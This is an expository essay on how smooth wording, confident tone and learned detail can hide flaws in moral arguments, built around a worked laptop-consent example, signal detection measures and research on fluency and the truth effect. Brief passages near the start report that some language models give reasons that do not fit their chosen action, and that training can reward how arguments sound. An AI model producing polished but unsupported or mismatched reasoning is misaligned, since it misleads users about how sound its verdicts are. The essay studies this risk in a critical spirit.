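# Fluency, confidence and eloquence as cues that hide flawed moral reasoning

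## What counts as a flawed moral argument, and which cues may hide the flaw

A moral argument offers reasons for a verdict about what someone may do, must do or should have done. Readers judge such arguments partly by their reasons and partly by how smoothly the prose reads, how sure the writer seems and whether the detail suggests learning. Polish means the features of a text that can change while its reasons stay the same, such as smooth wording, clear layout, length, correct spelling and balanced tone. Psychologists have studied how such cues sway people, but mostly with trivia, quiz questions and explanations of scientific findings rather than moral arguments.

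Large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, easily produce polished prose. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined 13 of them and found that they overwhelmingly answered moral dilemmas in the language of mature moral reasoning, whatever their size or design, and that in some models the stated reasons did not fit the chosen action. Training may add to the problem. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) warns that rewarding a model for good arguments can select for how arguments sound. But polished arguments can also have substance. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), leading models listed what a good analysis of a moral case should contain, and their lists included 83–89% of the considerations on professional philosophers' lists. A reader who distrusted every well-written argument would therefore reject many good ones.

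### One argument, written twice

Suppose a company lends its staff laptops under a policy with rules on passwords, software and repairs. The policy does not mention private messages. A manager asks a chatbot whether the company may read them and gets this answer:

> Staff accepted the laptop policy. So they agreed to have their private messages read. So reading the messages is fine.

The chatbot could also have written this:

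> The question is simpler than it first appears, and three short steps settle it.
>
> 1. Every member of staff accepted the company's laptop policy.
> 2. In accepting it they gave their consent, and that consent plainly extends to the reading of their private messages. (The word comes from the Latin *consentire*, "to feel together".)
> 3. Since staff have consented, reading the messages is clearly permissible.
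>
> Some employees will understandably feel uneasy, and their unease deserves respect. It does not change the answer.

Both versions move from accepting a policy to agreeing to have messages read, and neither gives a reason for that step. The longer one uses about four times as many words but adds no support. Its opening sentence presents the answer as easy, and the smooth, well-connected sentences that follow reinforce that impression. The numbering makes the passage look like a proof. "Plainly" and "clearly" make it sound certain, and "plainly" appears exactly where a reason is needed. The Latin is accurate but has no bearing on what the staff agreed to. The closing remarks sound balanced because they acknowledge that employees will feel uneasy, but they leave out the objection that employees never agreed.

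### Showing the flaw without settling the question

This gap is familiar in the philosophy of consent. *The Scope of Consent*, a reference entry, points out that someone who lets a visitor into her home has not agreed to let the visitor kiss her, and that a patient who consents to surgery on an ear has not consented to surgery on a foot. Consent permits some acts by some people and leaves the person's other rights in place.

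A defender of the laptop argument could reply that nobody who consents knows every detail of what will follow. The same entry gives the example of a patient who lets a clinician take blood and so permits the use of a syringe made in Scotland, even if she has no idea where it came from. Perhaps message-reading is a similar detail, part of what any laptop policy involves. But the defender must still supply the argument's missing step, which is a reason to class message-reading with the origin of the syringe rather than with the operation on the foot.

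The European Court of Human Rights considered a similar gap in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). The employer had warned Bărbulescu against using company resources for personal purposes. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Court's Grand Chamber found that the employer did not appear to have given enough notice of the extent of its monitoring, or of the possibility that it might read the messages themselves. The Council of Europe reported that the Court found the national authorities had not adequately protected Bărbulescu's right to respect for his private life and correspondence. The case was about notice, and a legal ruling does not settle a moral question, but the judges did not treat a warning against personal use as a sufficient warning about monitoring.

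A flawed moral argument, then, is an argument with a defect that a critic can show without first settling the moral question. The laptop case can illustrate several such defects:

- A missing step: nothing connects accepting the policy with agreeing to the reading of messages.
- A shifted meaning: "agreed" begins as "accepted a document" and ends as "permitted an act".
- A false premise: some employees never saw the policy, though the argument has all of them accepting it.
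- An ignored party: friends and relatives wrote many of the messages, and they signed nothing.

Ignoring an affected party is the most borderline of these flaws, because people can disagree about whose interests count. But a critic can show that the correspondents exist, that the company would read their words too, and that the argument leaves them out. The omission matters partly because, according to *The Scope of Consent*, a person's consent typically releases others only from duties they owe to that person.

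None of this proves that reading the messages would be wrong. The company might be tracing a fraud or have a court order. Someone who thinks the reading is permissible can still admit that this argument fails to show it. People who find the reading outrageous can also reject the argument for a bad reason, which is that they dislike its conclusion.

Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, applied a standard of this kind to AI moral arguments. They borrowed three tests from the philosopher Trudy Govier: whether the premises are acceptable, whether they are relevant to the conclusion, and whether together they give sufficient grounds for it. An irrelevant premise cannot support the conclusion, so an argument that fails on relevance also fails on grounds. But an argument with true and relevant premises can still fail on grounds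 alone, as the laptop argument does. Nine models each gave verdicts on 200 ambiguous dilemmas and then answered critical questions about their reasoning. Arguments from consequences and from duty could both score well, as could arguments for opposite verdicts.

Two AI judges agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed any test, and people settled the remaining cases. This agreement suggests that judges can apply such a standard without an answer key, although two AI systems may share blind spots. Relevance failures stayed below 0.5% for every model, and failures were concentrated in insufficient grounds. Not all of the failures for insufficient grounds were missing steps like the one in the laptop case. Most arose when a model narrowed a claim under questioning, and Henselmans and colleagues concede that they cannot determine from their scoring whether the narrowing was justified.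 They treat only outright self-contradiction and reliance on false premises as indefensible in the strict sense.

### Judging the argument and agreeing with the verdict

People find it hard to separate whether a conclusion follows from whether it is believable, even where logic supplies a definite answer. Bialek and Terbeck give an example in *Can cognitive psychological research on reasoning enhance the discussion around moral judgments?* (2016). The argument is that all famous musicians are creative and all drug users are creative, so all famous musicians use drugs. The conclusion does not follow, since two groups can share a trait without overlapping, but many readers find it believable and accept the argument. In an experiment by Evans and colleagues, described in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, participants called invalid arguments valid about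 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable.

Marin, Lindeman and Svedholm-Häkkinen (2024), in *Susceptibility to poor arguments*, found the same effect with everyday arguments on contested topics. They asked 1,325 Finns to rate 50 short fallacies about euthanasia, cannabis, immigration, nuclear power and genetically modified food, from 1 for "very poorly justified" to 5 for "very well justified". They told participants to be objective and consider only the quality of the justifications. Even so, participants rated fallacies for their own side 2.63 on average, and fallacies for the other side 1.98. Personal attacks were the easiest to spot, with a mean of 1.71. Slippery slopes, such as the claim that legal euthanasia would lead people to kill troublesome elderly parents, were among the hardest, with a mean of 2.67.

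Some readers did better than others, and one measure Marin and colleagues used to explain the difference was a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), which is used throughout this field. Frederick (2005) introduced the test in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* as three questions meant to capture whether a person stops to check the first answer that comes to mind. The Finnish study used a five-question variant that included this item: Sally is making sun tea. Its concentration doubles every hour, and it is ready after six hours. When does it reach half its final strength? The answer that comes quickly is three hours, but the correct answer is five, because the strength doubles in the last hour. Participants who scored higher tended to rate the fallacies as worse justified, with a modest correlation of −0.29. The questions also require some arithmetic, so a low score can reflect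 weak number skills as well as hasty answering.

### Sensitivity and acceptance bias

Marin and colleagues compared only ratings of fallacies and used the strong arguments in their study as filler, so it is unclear whether participants missed the flaws in arguments for their own side or rated all arguments for that side more generously, including good ones. Any experiment on polished prose faces the same ambiguity. If readers accept more flawed arguments when the prose is better, the prose may have hidden the flaws or made readers more willing to accept any argument.

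Signal detection theory, which began in the study of perception, separates the two. It assumes that every argument strikes a reader as having some degree of strength, that sound arguments strike the reader as stronger on average, and that the two groups overlap. The reader accepts whatever lies above a personal threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in units of their spread. Acceptance bias, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. If H is the share of sound arguments a reader accepts and F the share of flawed ones, then

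d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve: 50% becomes 0, larger shares become positive numbers and smaller shares negative ones. A d′ of zero means that the reader cannot tell the groups apart at all. A lower c means readier acceptance. Trippas, Handley and Verde (2014), in *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning*, set out both measures for people judging whether arguments are valid.

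In an example with invented figures, a reader who sees plain text accepts 80% of sound arguments and 40% of flawed ones. The z values are 0.84 and −0.25, so d′ is about 1.09 and c about −0.29. The table, whose figures are also invented, adds two ways polish might change that reader's judgments.

| Text | Sound accepted | Flawed accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
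| Polish that lowers the threshold | 90% | 57% | 1.11 | −0.73 |
| Polish that hides flaws | 82% | 66% | 0.50 | −0.66 |

If the reader accepts 90% of sound arguments and 57% of flawed ones, they accept more of both but discriminate between them as well as before. The gap shrinks from 40 percentage points to 33, but percentages bunch up as they approach 100, and the z values correct for that. If the reader instead accepts 82% of sound arguments and 66% of flawed ones, acceptance of sound arguments barely rises while acceptance of flawed ones rises by 26 points, and sensitivity falls by more than half.

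The remedy depends on which problem the reader has. A reader whose threshold has dropped can return to the old results by being stricter. When polish hides the flaws, the reader needs help finding them, because restoring the original threshold of −0.29 with a d′ of 0.50 would still leave the reader accepting about 71% of sound arguments and 52% of flawed ones.

The simple formulas assume that judgments of sound and flawed arguments are equally spread out, and Trippas and colleagues warn that real data often break this assumption. Their alternative measure of sensitivity is

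d<sub>a</sub> = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

where s compares the two spreads and comes from readers' confidence ratings. When s is 1, the formula reduces to d′. Using this version and the matching measure of bias, they had 76 students judge 64 short logical arguments each. Bias was −0.62 for arguments with believable conclusions and 0.14 for those with unbelievable ones, a large drop in the threshold. Sensitivity was also somewhat lower when the conclusion was believable, at 0.57 against 0.76. An agreeable verdict can thus affect both measures at once, and a careful test of polish has to hold the verdict constant.

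*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the same tools to AI models deciding whether to act, and *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies them to people deciding whether to follow an AI that disagrees with their first answer. In the second paper, H is the share of correct advice people accept and F is the share of incorrect advice they accept. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* lists low sensitivity, a low threshold for acceptance and a bias towards one's own side as separate reasons people believe falsehoods.

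No answer key marks moral verdicts as correct or incorrect, so a "sound" argument has to mean one free of the defect under test. In a sound version of the laptop argument, the policy would say that the company may read private messages, staff would have read and accepted that clause, and the argument would conclude only that they agreed to it. An experimenter would then write both the sound and the flawed version in plain prose and again in polished prose. Bialek and Terbeck apply signal detection to ethics differently. They propose that strong emotions about causing harm shift a person's threshold for approving an act. That threshold concerns acts in dilemmas, so it does not measure how well anyone judges an argument.

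### Three views of what polish does

Readers may take processing fluency, the ease with which they read or understand a text, as a sign that the text is true. They may also use a confidence heuristic, treating a sure tone as a sign that the writer knows the subject. Technical or learned detail may have a seductive allure, making a weak explanation look better than it is even when the detail explains nothing.

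All of these views make the same prediction about the polished laptop answer, but they predict different effects when someone edits it. Deleting the Latin makes the passage quicker to read, so the fluency view predicts more acceptance, while the allure view predicts less. Changing "plainly extends" to "may extend" adds a hedge, which signals doubt. The confidence view therefore predicts a clear drop in acceptance, but the fluency view predicts little change because the sentence is no harder to read.

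These cues also differ in whether the reader is judging the statement or its writer. Ease of reading is a property of the statement, whoever wrote it. A confident tone is informative only if the writer is more confident when they know more. A reader may assume this of a colleague, but has less reason to assume it of a chatbot that sounds equally sure of everything.

Finally, the views differ in their predictions for sensitivity (d′) and threshold (c). A writer can add smooth wording and a confident tone to both flawed and sound arguments, so the simplest forms of the fluency and confidence views predict a lower threshold and unchanged sensitivity. The allure view predicts lower sensitivity, which is more worrying. If irrelevant detail seems to supply a missing reason, it should help flawed arguments more than sound ones, which have no reason missing.

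## The view that prose which is easy to read feels true

Readers can feel whether a text is easy or hard to read without knowing what makes it so. Psychologists who study processing fluency, among them Norbert Schwarz, Rolf Reber, Adam Alter, Daniel Oppenheimer and Christian Unkelbach, propose that people use this feeling as information about whatever they are judging. Schwarz (2023) applies the idea to beauty as well as truth. Because ease affects both judgments, a reader is likely to find an easy sentence both beautiful and true, even when the ease comes from something irrelevant to either.

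Treating ease as a sign of truth is reasonable. A statement is easier to process when it fits what the reader already knows, when it is coherent and when the reader has heard it from many people, and true statements probably have these advantages more often than false ones. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* presents a formal model in which believing repeated statements more improves accuracy, provided the source is credible. But a clear font or a practised writer also makes a statement easier to process. A reviewer pointed out in the *Peer Review File* of a recent meta-analysis that people are insensitive to where this ease comes from, so they mistake the effect of a readable font for coherence or consensus.

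### How a feeling becomes a judgment

Unkelbach and Greifeneder, in *A general model of fluency effects in judgment and decision making*, compare ease of reading to the cues people use to see depth. The images on the retina are flat, so people infer distance from signs such as one object overlapping another, or the denser texture of surfaces far away. Readers cannot observe truth directly either, so they infer it from cues that include their knowledge of the subject and how easily the text reads. They often fail to give each cue the weight it deserves.

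In this model, ease affects a judgment only if the reader feels it, connects it with the statement and takes it to mean something. People have little access to their own mental processing, but they notice when it feels easy, just as they notice hunger without having access to their blood sugar. They can't tell from the feeling alone what caused it. It could come from good light or a quiet room, but readers tend to connect it with whatever stands out, which is usually the text. If they realise that a page is hard to read only because of its font, they can discount the difficulty, which then influences their judgment less or not at all.

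How people interpret ease of reading depends partly on experience. Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, describe an experiment in which Unkelbach (2007) trained people to associate ease with falsehood by showing them false statements in high contrast and true ones in low contrast. Afterwards, participants judged repeated statements less likely to be true than new ones, the reverse of the usual result. Scholl, Greifeneder and Bless (2014), in *When Fluency Signals Truth*, found that people also learn whether to rely on ease. Their participants judged obscure trivia in more and less readable colours, and relied on readability more when earlier feedback had made it seem a good guide to truth.

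The polished version of the laptop argument suggests how ease of reading could hide a flaw. Phrases such as "in accepting it" and "since staff have consented" link each sentence to the one before, so the reader moves easily from the policy to the private messages. When an argument reads this smoothly, its steps usually do connect. A reader who takes the smoothness as a sign that they connect here will overlook the missing step.

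Even at its strongest, this view rests on a large assumption. Most of the evidence concerns fonts, colours and repeated sentences. It applies to prose only if ease has the same effect on judgment whatever produces it, as Schwarz (2004) and Alter and Oppenheimer (2009) both claimed.

### Ease that the reader did not expect

People seldom notice ease unless it differs from what they expected or from what came just before. Unkelbach and Greifeneder borrow an example from Whittlesea and Williams (1998). People at breakfast don't notice how easily they recognise their own family, but they would immediately notice a stranger at the table, or a friend's face in a crowd of strangers.

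Unkelbach and Greifeneder report an experiment by Dechêne, Stahl, Hansen and Wänke (2009) that tested this with trivia. Some participants judged a list that mixed statements they had seen before with new ones, while others judged only old statements or only new ones. The old statements seemed truer than the new ones only in the mixed lists, where participants could feel the difference from one item to the next.

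If this holds for prose, someone who reads one chatbot all day finds every answer equally smooth and has little reason to notice the smoothness. The same answer should have more influence when it appears among clumsy comments from other people, or when it is easy to read but addresses a question the reader expected to find hard, as many people expect moral dilemmas to be.

### Legibility and repetition

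Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, varied how easy statements were to read without repeating any of them. They showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that stood out well or poorly against a white background. Participants called the clearer statements true more often than chance, and the fainter ones about as often as chance. Calio, Musch and Nadarevic cite the result as support for the role of fluency in judgments of truth, since the colour of the text has no bearing on whether a statement is true.

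The effect was small, however, at d = 0.13, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of scores. Its reliability is also in doubt. Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke (2008) had reported that contrast affects truth judgments when it changes unexpectedly, as the argument about expectation predicts. Aktepe and Heck (2025) tried to replicate this result in two online studies, reported in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, but neither the level of contrast nor a sudden change in it affected how true the statements seemed. Participants did read the high-contrast statements faster, so the colours had changed how easy the statements were to read, as intended. Aktepe and Heck then pooled their data with the published studies and concluded that the effect of contrast may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

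The evidence that repetition makes statements feel true is much stronger. Riesthuis and Woods (2024), in *That's just like, your opinion, man*, describe the early demonstration by Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), who asked people to rate the validity of true and false statements on three occasions two weeks apart. One false statement was that divorce is found only in technically advanced societies. Some statements appeared each time, and participants rated these as more valid than new ones, whether they were true or false. Psychologists call this the truth effect, or the illusory truth effect.

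Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 366 effect sizes and 31,184 participants. They had reason to suspect that the literature exaggerates, because an earlier review had found that 96% of studies on the effect reported statistically significant results. When journals prefer positive findings, small studies tend to reach print only if chance has inflated their results. Ye and colleagues found this pattern and corrected for it with a method called PEESE, which in its basic form fits the line

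g<sub>i</sub> = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub> × SE<sub>i</sub>² + error

where g<sub>i</sub> is the effect in study i (g is d with an adjustment for small samples) and SE<sub>i</sub> is its standard error, which is larger in smaller studies. The corrected estimate is β<sub>0</sub>, the effect one would expect from a study so large that its standard error was zero.

The supplementary tables of Ye and colleagues give an average effect of 0.57 before the PEESE correction (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 0.64) and 0.37 after it (0.30 to 0.44), which is still well above zero. If scores follow bell curves, a random score from the repeated statements would be higher than a random score from the new ones about 66% of the time on the first estimate and 60% on the second, where 50% would mean no effect. The correction is uncertain because PEESE becomes less accurate when studies differ as much as these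 do. Most of the studies also lacked preregistration, meaning that the researchers had not published their plans in advance.

The effect of legibility in Reber and Schwarz's experiment (0.13) was roughly a quarter of the uncorrected effect of repetition. It was about a third of the corrected effect, but that comparison overstates the relative effect of legibility, because nobody has applied the same correction to it. Parks and Toth (2006) varied fonts and found a similarly small effect (0.12), which appeared only in combination with another factor.

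The meta-analysis gives less support to the idea that ease makes a statement seem true only when people can compare it with harder ones. The truth effect was larger when each participant judged both old and new statements (0.38) than when separate groups judged them (0.17), as predicted. But only five effect sizes came from separate groups, and the difference was far from significant.

### Whether all ease is alike

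These results count against the claim that the source of ease does not matter. Vogel and colleagues propose instead that people rely on the kind of ease that is relevant to the question. Perceptual fluency is the ease of seeing the words, and conceptual fluency is the ease of understanding what they mean. Because truth concerns meaning, conceptual fluency should affect judgments of truth more than perceptual fluency does.

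One experiment varied both how easy statements were to understand and how easy they were to see. Participants first read trivia such as "The second of Gulliver's travels led to Brobdingnag." They later saw some of the same facts in different words, mixed with new ones, in high or low contrast. Because the wording had changed, the repeated facts were easier to understand but no easier to see. Repetition affected how true the statements seemed more than contrast did, while contrast had the greater effect on how attractive they looked.

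The reviewer in the *Peer Review File* objects to conclusions of this kind. Repetition may affect judgments of truth more than contrast does because seeing a statement once before makes reading it easier than a change of colour does. Researchers would have to match the two for felt ease before comparing them. The objection is fair for experiments that measure only judgments of truth. It is weaker against Vogel and colleagues, who found that contrast affected aesthetic judgments more than repetition did, which should not have happened if the contrast were too weak to matter.

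In polished prose, clear wording and good order mainly help a reader grasp the meaning, so they are more like repetition than like a clear font. The failures with fonts and colours would then be weak evidence against the fluency view as it applies to AI writing.

But repetition may not work through ease. Unkelbach and Rom (2017) proposed a referential theory, in which a statement seems true when its terms call up connected, coherent material in memory. The first reading of a sentence about Brobdingnag links the name with Gulliver, and at the second reading the link is already there. Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between repetition in the same words (0.36) and repetition of the gist in new ones (0.63, from only 16 effects), and they note that both theories can explain this. Someone who reads a polished argument for the first time has no links left over from an earlier reading,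 so if the referential theory accounts for most of the truth effect, 0.37 is weak evidence about the effect of good style.

### What repetition changes in the reader

The average effect does not show how repetition influences a decision. Stump, Schumacher and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*, studied this with a diffusion model, which uses both people's answers and their response times. In such a model, the reader gathers noisy evidence until it reaches one of two boundaries, "true" or "false". The drift rate is the speed and direction in which the evidence accumulates. The starting point may be midway between the boundaries or closer to one of them, which would be a bias toward that answer. The time spent reading the words and pressing the key is counted separately, as nondecision time.

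In the simplest version, with the noise scaled to 1, the chance of answering "true" is

P(true) = (1 − e<sup>−2vaw</sup>) / (1 − e<sup>−2va</sup>)

where v is the drift rate towards "true", a is the distance between the boundaries and w is the starting point, from 0 at "false" to 1 at "true". When v is zero, the formula reduces to w.

Suppose a reader has no idea whether a statement is true and says "true" half the time, and repetition raises this to 60%. Bias could explain the rise if the starting point moves from 0.5 to 0.6 while the evidence still favours neither side. The uptake of evidence could also explain it if the reader starts midway but, with a boundary separation of a = 2, the drift rate rises from 0 to 0.2. Both explanations predict the same proportion of "true" answers, so telling them apart requires response times. The shifted starting point makes "true" answers faster than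 "false" ones, whereas drift from a midway start leaves them equally fast.

Stump and colleagues had 75 people judge new and repeated statements ten minutes or a week after the first reading. Repetition moved the starting point towards "true", raised the drift rate and shortened nondecision time, and all of these effects were weaker after a week. In a second experiment, 81 people read a question they had or had not seen before and then judged a one-word answer to it, which separated the time spent reading the question from the time spent deciding. The bias towards "true" is the more secure finding because it remained in this experiment, whereas the effect on drift disappeared when the model used only the time after the answer appeared. The effect on drift returned when the model also included reading time, perhaps because people begin to gather evidence before the question ends.

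Repetition can change drift without reducing sensitivity (d′). If it pushes the evidence for true and false statements towards "true" by the same amount, the reader still tells them apart about as well as before. The meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues fits this reading, with effects of 0.46 for true statements and 0.33 for false ones and no significant difference between them. For trivia, then, repetition looks mainly like a lowered threshold for acceptance, as the simplest form of the fluency view predicts.

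### From truth to wrongness

It is less clear how ease of reading should affect moral judgments. Suppose a sentence about a man cheating his sister is easy to read. It may seem truer, which should make him look worse. But easy reading is also mildly pleasant, and a reader who mistakes that pleasure for a reaction to the deed may find the deed less bad.

In *Easy on the mind, easy on the wrongdoer* (Laham, Alter and Goodwin, 2009), participants read about a series of moral violations, printed in easy or difficult fonts. Some were as easy to read as the ones before them, and others were suddenly easier or harder. Participants rated the suddenly easier violations as less wrong than the suddenly harder ones.

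*Easy on the mind, easy on the wrongdoer?* (Nadarevic and Kroneisen, 2020) reports five studies, with 694 participants in total, none of which reproduced the finding. Two studies changed the background behind the text, two changed the font and one changed the spacing between words. The scenarios included breaches of convention as well as moral offences. Participants' feelings about the scenarios did strongly predict their wrongness ratings.

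Grolleau, Mzoughi and Wright (2022), in *Fluency and the perceived ethicality of corporate social (ir)responsibility*, reported the opposite effect in three experiments. People judged corporate misconduct less unethical when the text was hard to read, which Grolleau and colleagues attribute to more deliberate thinking. The effect did not extend to good corporate deeds, and it appeared only among people who scored higher on moral relativism, a measure of doubt about universal moral rules. Because the experiments concerned companies rather than individuals, they do not strictly contradict Laham and colleagues. But with one result in each direction and five failures to replicate, there is no good reason to expect legibility to change moral judgments in either direction.

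The evidence is again stronger for repetition. *The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) reported seven experiments with 3,301 people in which wrongdoings seemed less unethical after participants had read about them before. *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical* (Pillai, Fazio and Effron) put the average difference in the laboratory at 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. Effron's explanation is that people feel less anger with each reading and so condemn the wrongdoing less.

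Laboratory participants read the descriptions minutes apart, without distractions. Pillai and colleagues tested the effect in daily life. For 15 days they texted people five headlines a day, including invented reports of corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. Some of these reports arrived once and others day after day. On the sixteenth day, 607 people rated how unethical the wrongdoing was in 16 invented headlines, eight they had received and eight they had not. The familiar wrongdoings scored 79.40 out of 100 and the new ones 80.85. The difference is reliable but very small (d<sub>z</sub> = 0.12, a version of d for comparisons within the same people), and people still firmly condemned the familiar wrongdoings. Judgments generally grew more lenient with more repetitions, whereas in one of Effron's earlier experiments they had softened between the first and second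 reading but not between the second and sixth.

The same participants also rated the familiar headlines as more likely to be true. This is hard to explain if moral judgment simply follows felt truth, because people should be angrier at a company that really harmed animals than at one in a made-up story. Pillai and colleagues considered whether people excuse wrongs that seem real in order to keep believing that the world is just, which would reconcile the two results. But anger also played a key part in their results, and reduced anger is the simpler explanation.

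The moral repetition effect is real, but it gives little support to the view that easily read prose feels true, because it concerns how people feel about an act after reading about it several times. A long exchange with a chatbot that keeps returning to the same harm might soften a reader's judgment of that harm, but clumsy prose could have the same effect.

### Long words do not help

Many writers choose long words hoping to sound intelligent. The fluency view predicts that this will backfire, because long and unusual words slow the reader down. Oppenheimer tested this prediction in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006).

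In the first of five experiments, Oppenheimer took personal statements from applicants to graduate school and replaced their nouns, verbs and adjectives with the longest synonyms in a thesaurus. Readers were less willing to admit the writers of the inflated versions. But a thesaurus often supplies a word that does not quite fit, so readers may have been reacting to misused words rather than to difficulty. Two further experiments help to address this problem. In one, people read one of two published translations of the same passage of Descartes, and those who read the simpler translation rated the author as more intelligent. In the other, Oppenheimer replaced the long words in a dissertation abstract with shorter ones. Any badly fitting substitutes should have hurt the simpler version this time, but readers still rated its author as more intelligent.

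The last two experiments changed only how the text was printed. A hard-to-read font made the author seem less intelligent. Faint print from a printer low on toner made the author seem more intelligent, apparently because readers could see what was causing the difficulty and made too much allowance for it. This pattern fits Unkelbach and Greifeneder's model, in which difficulty should count against a text only when readers attribute the difficulty to the text.

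Oppenheimer's results are evidence against the idea that ornate prose impresses people. They suggest that the risk from AI writing lies in the clear, plain, well-ordered sentences that good writers also aim for, so readers cannot avoid it by distrusting fancy vocabulary. But Oppenheimer asked readers about the author's intelligence or fitness for graduate school, and a reader can think a writer is clever and still reject the argument.

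### How little of this concerns arguments

Of the 366 effects in the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues, 309 came from single declarative statements and 43 from headlines. Only 12 came from unverifiable claims, such as opinions and marketing slogans. The truth effect was no weaker for these, at 0.47, though the interval runs from 0.20 to 0.73. The effect may therefore extend to moral assertions, but that would not show that it extends to moral arguments.

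In *The Impact of Repetition-Induced Familiarity on Agreement with Weak and Strong Arguments*, Moons, Mackie and Garcia-Marques (2009) found that repetition made both weak and strong arguments more persuasive to people who paid little attention to the content. When people paid closer attention, repetition no longer made the weak arguments more persuasive. That is encouraging for careful readers, but the study did not test whether making arguments easier to read has the same effect as repeating them.

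Researchers have occasionally varied wording, with mixed results. Vogel and colleagues cite a study by McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) in which aphorisms seemed truer when they rhymed. Other psychologists had reported that concrete wording makes statements seem truer, but Henderson examined this claim in a doctoral thesis and found considerable reason to doubt it. Schmidt and Heck (2024), in *The Relevance of Syntactic Complexity for Truth Judgments*, presented the same trivia in simple or complicated sentences. Participants read the complicated versions more slowly but did not judge them less true. This is stronger evidence against the fluency view than any failed experiment with fonts, because sentence structure is part of what makes prose easy to read.

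All of these wording studies used single sentences. But an argument can be flawed even when every sentence in it is true, because the flaw may lie in a step between sentences, as in the laptop argument. Few experiments have varied the prose around such a step while keeping the reasons the same.

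## The view that a confident tone passes for knowledge

Readers may judge a text by how sure its writer sounds, as well as by how easily it reads. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, proposed that people use a confidence heuristic, assuming that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

In each of three experiments, college students compared two fictional financial advisers who had estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, meaning that the estimates roughly matched how often the stocks rose. The other gave more extreme estimates and was overconfident. Students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and to think that adviser knew more. In the third experiment, the advisers' confidence also affected how many correct judgments students thought each had made,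 so confidence can distort a reader's impression of the track record that might reveal overconfidence.

### Why following the surer speaker often works

The heuristic is reasonable when an adviser's tone varies with their knowledge. The chance that a sure-sounding answer is right is

P(right | sure) = p × s<sub>R</sub> / [p × s<sub>R</sub> + (1 − p) × s<sub>W</sub>]

where p is the share of the adviser's answers that are right, s<sub>R</sub> is the share of right answers that the adviser gives in a sure tone, and s<sub>W</sub> is the share of wrong answers given in that tone. Suppose a colleague is right 60% of the time, and sounds sure in 80% of their right answers and 30% of their wrong ones. Their sure answers are then right 80% of the time and their hesitant ones 30%. Now suppose a chatbot is also right 60% of the time but sounds sure in 95% of its answers, right or wrong. Its sure answers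 are still right only 60% of the time, and a reader who treats it like the colleague will expect 80%.

People's confidence is some evidence that they are right. In *Confident judgments of (mis)information veracity are more, rather than less, accurate*, Banerjee, Rocklage and colleagues (2026) asked 503 people to judge whether news headlines were true. Participants who were confident in a specific judgment were more likely to be right, but those with more confidence in their abilities generally were less accurate. A style that sounds sure of everything is closer to general self-confidence, so readers should treat it as little evidence that the writer is right.

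People can also sound more confident than their knowledge warrants without being dishonest. Wixted and Wells (2017) describe how a police officer might tell a hesitant eyewitness that they have picked the right suspect. The witness then sounds sure when asked again, and a jury may convict an innocent person because of that sincere confidence.

### When the confident speaker turns out to be wrong

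People trust a confident speaker less after catching them in an error. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment in which participants at first found a confident witness to a car accident more credible than an unconfident one. They then learned, as The Psychologist recounts, that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they were doing earlier that day, and came to find the unconfident witness more credible. A mistake hurts the credibility of someone who sounded certain more than that of someone who admitted doubt, because it shows that the speaker's certainty is a poor guide to whether they are right.

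MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney conclude from two further experiments that people rely on a speaker's confidence only when they have no other information, and override it when they learn how well that confidence matches the speaker's accuracy. The students in Price and Stone's study nevertheless preferred the overconfident adviser. This may be because a witness's mistake is easy to see, whereas an adviser's habit of saying "90%" too often shows only over many forecasts. A missing step in a moral argument is also easy to overlook, so a confident tone may never count against the writer.

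Some readers distrust a very sure tone. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) found that low scorers on the Cognitive Reflection Test took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while high scorers tended to take it as a sign of incompetence. Enjoying thinking is apparently not enough to make people distrust confidence, because Price and Stone's results suggested that students higher in "need for cognition", a measure of how much people like to think, preferred the overconfident adviser more strongly.

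The suspicion that Palmeira and Heath observed disappeared when the context suggested that the outcome really was fairly certain. The opening of the polished laptop argument may have a similar effect. It calls the question "simpler than it first appears", which gives a reflective reader a reason to accept the "plainly" and "clearly" that follow. But Palmeira and Heath studied forecasts about investments, products and sports, where people eventually find out who was right.

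### How readers respond to tone in AI answers

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of tone by showing 25 people hard questions about capital cities with only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's". Participants chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer themselves. They relied on it about 90% of the time after confident openings and after plain ones such as "The answer is", but about 10% of the time after hedged ones. Readers therefore seem to take the absence of doubt as confidence, so deleting "plainly" and "clearly" from the laptop argument might do little to make it sound less sure.

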